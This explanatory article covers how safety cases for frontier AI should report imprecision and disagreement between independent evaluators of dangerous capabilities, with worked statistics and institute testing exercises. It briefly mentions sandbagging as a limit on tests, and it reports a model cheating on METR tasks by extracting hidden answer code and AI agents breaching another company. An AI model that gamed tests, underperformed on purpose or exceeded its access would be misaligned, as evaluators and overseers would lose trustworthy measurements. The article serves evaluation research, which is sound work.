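# Reporting disagreement between independent evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities in safety cases

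## What does a safety case do with a dangerous-capability score?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, from which they later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Much of the evidence consists of dangerous-capability estimates, which are measured scores for how well a model performs tasks that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Several organisations may measure the same model and get different results. Whoever writes the safety case then has to report both how unsure each organisation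 is of its own figure and how far apart the figures are, two things that are easily confused.

The developer normally writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it four parts: the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which these hold. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. To turn test results into a safety case, the developer therefore has to explain why they are enough.

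### The inability argument

A developer's simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even with every safeguard switched off. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for hacking. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is something like a test result or an expert's opinion, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. Most of the reasoning in the template is either decomposition, which splits a broad claim into narrower ones, or substitution, which replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one.

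The developer first claims that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It leaves new kinds of attack to monitoring after release. For conventional attacks, it lists "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

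Testing the model on a real power station would be dangerous, so the evaluator substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Ideally, the threshold comes from experiments showing how well human non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level and that this risk model is therefore no cause for concern. Once the developer has ruled out the other risk models in the same way, it concludes that release is acceptable as far as conventional hacking is concerned.

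Each step can fail, and Goemans and colleagues include the possible failures in the template as "defeaters". For example, an evaluator under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, or volunteers in a baseline experiment may lack the motivation of real attackers. More fundamentally, Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in the template, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. They also say that AI developers call a system safe because tests at the time of release found no problems, whereas an aerospace engineer argues from design decisions made throughout development. That criticism applies especially to inability arguments, which rely mostly on the test score.

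In August 2024 AISI, the British government's AI institute, wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. This kind of inability argument has since become much harder to make, at least for hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, another AI company, over the summer of 2026. Safety cases still need capability scores, however. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on its own initiative.

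### The score, its interval and the threshold

Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. This score is hard to interpret without its estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluator set out to estimate. The estimand specifies the model version, the tasks, the tools, the time and computing power allowed, and what counts as success. One evaluator might give the model a single try at each task and no web browser, while another might allow ten tries and a browser. If they report 25% and 60%, their results do not contradict each other, because they measured different quantities.

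Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to draw out a model's best performance. It includes tools and budget, prompts, software that lets the model act over many steps, and fine-tuning on worked examples. The template's most demanding standard is to keep refining all of these until further effort yields little. The score will be too low if the evaluator stops too early or if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms because it is being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is therefore usually only a lower bound on what the model could do, and current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

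An evaluator may report an uncertainty interval around the score. If the model succeeds in 40 of 100 separate attempts, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. With 4 successes in 10 attempts, the score is the same, but the interval is about 10% to 70% (the formula is crude for so few attempts).

What "95%" means depends on the kind of interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the evaluator repeated the whole measurement many times. The 95% describes the method's reliability, not the probability that the true value lies in this particular range. A 95% credible interval gives that probability, which the evaluator calculates by stating in advance how plausible each possible success rate is, then updating those judgements with the test results. The two intervals can be almost identical, so evaluators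 have to say which kind they are reporting.

The developer compares the score with a capability threshold, the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes frameworks that require a company to apply mitigations when a model crosses such a threshold, and then to assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

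A range of possible values fits awkwardly with a decision to release or not. Goemans and colleagues concede that the claims in their template are binary, so a claim with enough evidence behind it is treated as certain in the rest of the argument. They suggest attaching a probability to each claim and carrying these through to the top-level claim. AISI similarly says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and possible sandbagging then matter more. If the threshold is 55% and the model scores 5%, an error of a few points wouldn't change the decision. At 45% it could, so a second measurement becomes much more valuable.

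### Who else measures, and why

An independent evaluator is a body other than the developer that runs its own measurement or analysis. In 2026 some of these are government institutes, such as Britain's AISI. Its American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Other evaluators are commercial contractors or non-profits. Among the non-profits, METR studies how well models work autonomously and SecureBio tests biological capabilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's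 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counts 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings. It found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate for 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Companies may have responded privately, but an outsider cannot assume that an unwelcome score affected a release.

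The Frontier Model Forum sorts the work of outside assessors by its purpose:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the tests, examine the method, or follow the reasoning from results to conclusion. METR (2026) did the last of these when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from automated research and development.
- **Robustness** means approaching the same safety question with methods of the assessor's own choosing.
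- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or capacity it lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists who tried out their own biological scenarios on a model that refused nothing, and then scored how much it had helped.

The purpose of an assessment affects whether it produces a score comparable with the developer's. If the assessor can closely reproduce the developer's test conditions, rerunning the tests gives a second estimate of the same quantity. A robustness assessment usually estimates a different quantity, and a review of the reasoning may produce no estimate at all. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results are difficult to compare without technical standards for these evaluations. It also identifies results close to a decision threshold as good candidates for rerunning.

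Two evaluators who are independent of the developer can still make the same mistakes, because they may use the same public tasks and similar software, and both may be short of time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The developer can also shape the work in other ways. Under the terms OpenAI described in 2025, it can review and approve assessors' publications, though the payment it offers never depends on the result. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that under the newer arrangements the company in many cases approves the research teams' members and can choose which staff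 they speak to. These constraints don't show that any particular score is wrong, but if two evaluators had the same four days and the same restrictions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may have missed the same thing.

### Imprecision and disagreement

Suppose a builder who has only seen a roof from the street says it will cost between £2,000 and £8,000 to mend. That estimate is imprecise, and the homeowner should ask the builder to go up and inspect the roof. Now suppose two builders have inspected it, and one says £3,000 and the other £7,000, each give or take £200. Both estimates are precise, but they disagree, so the homeowner should ask what each builder found and whether they are pricing the same job.

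In capability testing, imprecision is the uncertainty within one evaluator's estimate, shown by the width of its interval. Disagreement is a difference between evaluators' estimates of the same quantity. Psychologists who study judgement call the first ambiguity and the second conflict. Disagreement can also arise within a single organisation. In 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than a year earlier. METR's team did not entirely agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it published a shared conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled.

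The following numbers are invented. Evaluators A and B test the same model on the same hacking tasks, under the same conditions, and each reports a 95% interval for the success rate. The capability threshold is 55%. The table shows three results they might get, with the middle of each interval as the evaluator's best estimate.

| Pair of intervals | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Best estimates (A, B) | Average of the endpoints |
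|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 10–70% | 30–50% | 40%, 40% | 20–60% |
| Overlapping | 10–50% | 30–70% | 30%, 50% | 20–60% |
| Disjoint | 0–30% | 40–90% | 15%, 65% | 20–60% |

In the nested pair, the evaluators have the same best estimate, but A is less sure of it. These could be the intervals worked out above, with A making 10 attempts and B making 100. A's interval extends past the threshold, but the obvious remedy is for A to run more attempts.

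The pair with overlapping intervals is harder to interpret. The best estimates are 20 points apart, yet both evaluators regard anything from 30% to 50% as plausible, and a gap of that size could be chance, which can be assessed statistically. Only B's interval crosses the threshold.

The two intervals in the disjoint pair do not overlap. A puts the model well below the threshold, while B's best estimate is that the model has passed it. One of them may have made a mistake or had an unlucky run, or their conditions may have differed in a way neither recorded. If their conditions differed, more attempts by the same methods would probably make each evaluator more confident in its own answer without bringing the two answers closer together.

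Suppose the developer averages the endpoints to get a single line for the safety case. The lower end is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 for the nested and overlapping pairs and (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 for the disjoint pair. The upper end is (50 + 70) / 2 = 60 for the first two and (30 + 90) / 2 = 60 for the third. All three pairs give the same range because it depends only on the mean of the two best estimates, which is 40% for each pair, and the mean of the two widths, which is 40 points. The result does not reflect the distance between the best estimates, which is 0 points for the nested pair, 20 for the overlapping pair and 50 for the disjoint pair.

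Other pooling rules treat the three pairs differently, but a regulator who reads only "20–60%, threshold 55%" will picture one imprecise measurement centred well below the threshold. That picture is badly wrong for the disjoint pair, because the centre of the averaged interval, 40%, lies outside A's range and at the bottom of B's.

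## What does one evaluator's interval cover, and what does it leave out?

A 95% interval covers only the sources of variation included in the evaluator's formula. These are usually random variation between runs and, if the evaluator used many tasks, the choice of tasks. The interval mostly leaves out grading mistakes and the effects of the evaluator's decisions about tools, budget and scoring. Those decisions can change a score by more than the interval's full width.

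### Ten attempts on one network

In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that the takeover would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58%. The Wilson interval, which runs from about 11% to 60%, is a better choice for so few attempts. The textbook formula calculates the margin of error as if the true success rate were the observed 30%. Wilson's method includes every true rate p for which a result of 30% would be unsurprising, meaning that p differs from 0.3 by at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

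The textbook formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which is reliable only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the stated level but falls to 89% in the worst case, with 11 attempts and a true rate of 95%.

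AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%. Because the model had changed, this result measures a different success rate from the first. These runs alone don't show that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

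AISI's own chart for this network shows the range from the worst run to the best, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. Extra runs usually narrow a confidence interval but can only widen this range.

### From these tasks to tasks like them

Ten runs on The Last Ones measure a model's performance on one network, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. To draw conclusions about similar networks, the evaluator has to treat the tasks, as well as the runs, as a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

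If the evaluator makes one attempt at each of many unrelated tasks, the textbook interval suits generalized accuracy, because the scores vary with both the choice of tasks and the model's luck on each one. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, which treats the tasks as fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's own questions while the evidence that they would differ on similar questions remains weak.

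Running the same tasks again averages out the luck between runs but adds no new tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the intraclass correlation ρ on a programming benchmark. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck between runs, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. With m runs per task, the variance of the average score is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, which never falls below ρ however large m is. Compared with a single run per task, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 23% at ρ = 0.59 and by less than 3% at ρ = 0.95.

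This could change the nested pair of intervals considerably. Suppose evaluator B's 100 attempts, which gave an interval of 30–50%, were ten attempts at each of ten tasks. The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies to AI testing, divides the number of attempts by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task. At ρ = 0.59 the design effect is 6.3, so B's 100 attempts are worth about 16 independent ones, and the interval for similar tasks grows to roughly 16–64%. At ρ = 0.95 it grows to about 10–70%, which is A's interval. B's original interval was much narrower than A's, but it covered only those ten tasks. With either value of ρ, B's wider interval crosses the 55% threshold. The correction is approximate, and these values of ρ come from programming rather than hacking, so an evaluator should estimate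 ρ from its own runs.

An average score doesn't show where the variation lies. NIST describes two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on any given question in the table set, but varied more from question to question, than in the fallacy set. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra runs on the fallacy set and from extra questions on the table set.

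Tasks can also resemble one another. If five hacking tasks all depend on the same encryption flaw, a model that doesn't know how to exploit it will probably fail all five, so the evaluator learns less than from five unrelated tasks. In Kaur's example, families of ten related prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family give a design effect of 1.9, which nearly halves the effective sample size. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters still produced intervals that missed the true rate too often in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

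### Human times and grading mistakes

Some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a success rate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes with a stated probability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The human times are measurements too, and often rough ones. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

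AISI calculates a 95% band around the horizon by resampling its data. It draws a random set of tasks from the suite and a random set of runs for each task, calculates the horizon, and repeats this 1,000 times. The band is the middle 95% of these estimates. The human times stay fixed throughout, so if every human time were 50% too long, every horizon would be 50% too long, and the band would shift upwards without getting wider relative to the horizon. The band does widen when the tasks are too easy for a model. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, which leaves little evidence about where its limit is.

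Grading can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score 41% on average (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05), which hardly matters. A model with a true rate of 1% would score about 6%, and further attempts would only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. Capture-the-flag exercises reduce the problem, because a program can check whether the model found the right string. The evaluator still has to decide how to score an attempt that found the string by a route the rules forbid.

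Three common kinds of 95% interval compare as follows:

| What could vary | Repeated attempts at one task | One attempt at each of many tasks | AISI's time-horizon band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck between runs | Included | Included | Included |
| Choice of tasks | Left out | Included | Included |
| Related tasks failing together | Left out | Left out, unless the evaluator adjusts for clusters | Left out |
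| Human times | Not used | Not used | Left out |
| A grader's systematic mistakes | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Tools, budget and scoring rule | Left out | Left out | Left out |

### What zero successes can show

An inability argument is easiest to make when the model never succeeds. But if it fails all 10 attempts, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved success impossible.

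A sounder calculation uses the chance of ten failures in a row, which is (1 − p)¹⁰ for a model with true success rate p. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. This bound is reassuring if the threshold is 55%, but much less so if a single break-in would do severe harm. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, yet an attacker with ten tries would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once.

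A model may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

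Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, should change a reader's mind. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to successful hacks. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. If 520 independent prompts produce none, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%, because a model with the 0.1% rate would still pass the test 59% of the time.

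A run of clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful answer, is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. To cut the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold, a tester needs 915 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. If the rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless, because at a rate of 1%, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. The calculation assumes the prompts are roughly independent, and a clean result is weaker evidence if they are related.

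Thousands of extra prompts can't substitute for a more discriminating test. Suppose a team's testing campaign would detect a capability 90% of the time when a model has it and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability fall ninefold. To learn the 90% figure, the team has to run the campaign on a "positive control", a model already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The method assumes that the model under test isn't hiding its abilities, and an expert's hundred probes count as one trial if each builds on the last.

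### Choices that move a score further than its interval

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a suite of software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating attempts, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

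Both of the other estimates lie outside the first interval because it accounts for limited data but not for the choice of rule on cheating. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The usual rule is defensible because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can write the program. But the model might have been able to write it if it had tried, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

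The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, can matter just as much. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The two scores isolate the effect of the harness unusually well, though the benchmark does not measure a dangerous capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

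Those headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. For comparison, a score of 62.7% from 100 independent pass-or-fail attempts would have a standard margin of error of about 9 points either way.

No fixed correction converts one harness's score into the other's. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter, where there was little room to improve. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses 54 models and 13 scaffolds, allows for a scaffold suiting one model better than another on a particular benchmark. This can change how models rank even when their average ability stays the same.

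Restrictive protocols can be useful. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that it can compare companies' models on equal terms. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that they read and write, on each task it uses to calculate time horizons. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit the newest ones succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. Scores from these protocols can mislead when they are reported without that context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

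A larger sample would not have prevented that mistake. With 10,000 independent attempts in the Standard harness, a score of 62.7% would have a 95% interval of about 62% to 64%, and the adapter's score at the same effort would be about 35 points above it. A narrow interval shows only how precisely the evaluator has measured the result of one procedure. A different harness or scoring rule can still produce a score far outside it.

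## How far apart are independent evaluators in practice?

If tools, budgets and scoring rules can change a score so much, evaluators who choose them separately should get different results. Checking this requires at least two bodies to test the same model on the same tasks and publish both scores, which rarely happens. The clearest case is a joint exercise by three governments in 2024, which used harmless tests. Its final scores differed by 0.2 to 9.4 percentage points.

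### Three institutes test Llama

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They were preparing for the first meeting of a new international network of such institutes and wanted to learn how to test a model together. Their technical staff met every week and wrote down the settings they chose.

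One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore at 89.9% and the other two around 95%.

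The teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software extracts the model's final answer from its text, and to limits on how much the model could write. A model can reason correctly and still score nothing if the software cuts it off too early or doesn't recognise its answer. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, which cut its apparent error rate by more than half. The original score would not have looked wrong if Singapore had been the only one testing.

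| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score in % | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The second test, SQuAD 2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text can't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so it penalises answers for both wrong and missing material. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for this test to see the effect. The American team spent extra time tuning its prompt and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Its prompt differed in both the reasoning and the instructions, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

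There was no bug to fix this time, and an average of the three scores would not describe the model's performance with any of the three prompts. Whether the institutes disagreed depends on what they were trying to estimate. If it was the model's performance with a basic prompt, the American score measured something else. If it was the model's best performance, all three were estimating the same thing, and the British and Singaporean scores were too low.

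The network, now called NAAIMES, has since written this distinction into its guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria when comparing models. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

The 2024 report doesn't define its "±", but the figures match one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a percentage of correct answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, this gives 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one. With SQuAD 2.0's 11,873 development questions, it gives 0.4 and 0.3, although the formula is only approximate for F1.

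Whether the GSM8K results overlap depends on what "±" means. If it marks a 95% interval, the British range is 94.2–95.4% and the American range is 95.9–96.9%, so they do not overlap. If it marks one standard error, the 95% intervals are about twice as wide, at roughly 93.6–96.0% and 95.4–97.4%, and they overlap. On SQuAD 2.0, the two results are far apart under either definition.

These gaps are a poor guide to how much results would differ on hacking or biology tests. The institutes acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning too easy to separate good models, and scores near 100% have little room to differ. A hacking test with long chains of steps gives two set-ups many more chances to diverge. However, the widest gap came from prompts that the teams had deliberately made different.

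### Hacking tests, one setting at a time

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the network's second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in 2025, tested agents (models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) and included hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the three members that ran the hacking tests were the Commission's AI Office, Britain's AISI and Australia.

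*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open models, called Model E and Model F. The institutes used two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, Cybench with 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode with 79 easier ones. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands in Bash and Python. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how each setting affects scores, and weaker evidence of how much three teams' scores would differ if each team designed its own test. The Cybench tests also used code written by the American institute, so a mistake in that code could have affected every Cybench score.

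Changing the prompt moved scores by up to six points. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts with the baseline prompt, 62.0% with extra reasoning instructions, and 62.8% with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Model F solved 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same three prompts. On Cybench, where neither model got much above 10%, average scores moved by at most about 1.5 points. The most elaborate prompt produced the highest score in the Llama exercise, but the elaborate prompts did worse than the plain one here, so more work on a prompt doesn't guarantee better elicitation.

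The institutes also tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, against a baseline of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F's other settings already stopped it from choosing unlikely words. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, has the two models the other way round. The full report is more likely to be right, since its explanation fits the settings it lists for each model. Either way, giving the two models the same temperature did not put them in equivalent conditions.

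In a statistical analysis of all the variations, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. Neither the prompts nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. The prompts may still affect scores, because AISI says the exercise had limited statistical power, few variations and only two models. A real drop of five points could go undetected.

The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The scores for these tasks depend heavily on the scoring rule. If a model solves a task three times out of ten, an evaluator who averages attempts gives it 0.3, while one who counts any success gives it 1, so two evaluators could publish very different scores from identical logs.

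Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference to Model E, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. It was using its tokens unproductively. But when Seah and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at 150,000 tokens, the success rate on Cybench barely reached 5%. Both models got most of their successes before 1 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 2.5 million tokens would therefore have agreed with one who allowed 5 million about these models, but AISI warns that more capable models may make better use of a larger budget.

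### What has followed

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three exercises by the network, which appears to have published no fourth. It finds that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks, checked results in Kiswahili and helped to analyse the hacking tests, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. Only three of the nine members in the third exercise ran the hacking tests, so the number of participants can overstate the number of measurements.

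The network's main product in 2026 was the guidance on automated testing. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, which matter most for a hacking score in a safety case. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will address agents next.

In July 2026 two members published a joint assessment of a newer model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026; CAISI was then the American institute's name). They found it well below the most recent leading models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The joint finding has the authority of two governments behind it, but a reader would need a separate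 score from each institute to learn how far apart they would have been on their own.

### Two trials of novices in biology

Some evaluators measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help. Two biology trials of uplift published in February 2026 seem at first to have sharply conflicting results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) achieved. With nine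 successes in total, the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the prespecified main result. Other measures also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

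The other trial took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) work mostly at SecureBio and at Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

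| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, each in one group | 10 who alternated between AI and no AI, and 47 in one group each |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Written questions, coding and design problems |
| Success means | Meeting a physical standard, such as keeping cells alive | A correct answer or working solution |
| Estimate | 1.42 | 4.16 |
| 95% interval | 0.74–2.62 | 2.63–6.87 |
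| Type of ratio | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |

The two intervals are 0.01 apart, but they are on different scales. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "more accurate". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which is only 3.6 times as high as 5%. The trial's adjusted figures are similar, rising from about 5% to over 17%.

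Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives a risk ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which overlaps slightly with Hong's. The conversion is rough because the 5% is an estimate, but it shows that the published intervals do not overlap partly because they are in different units.

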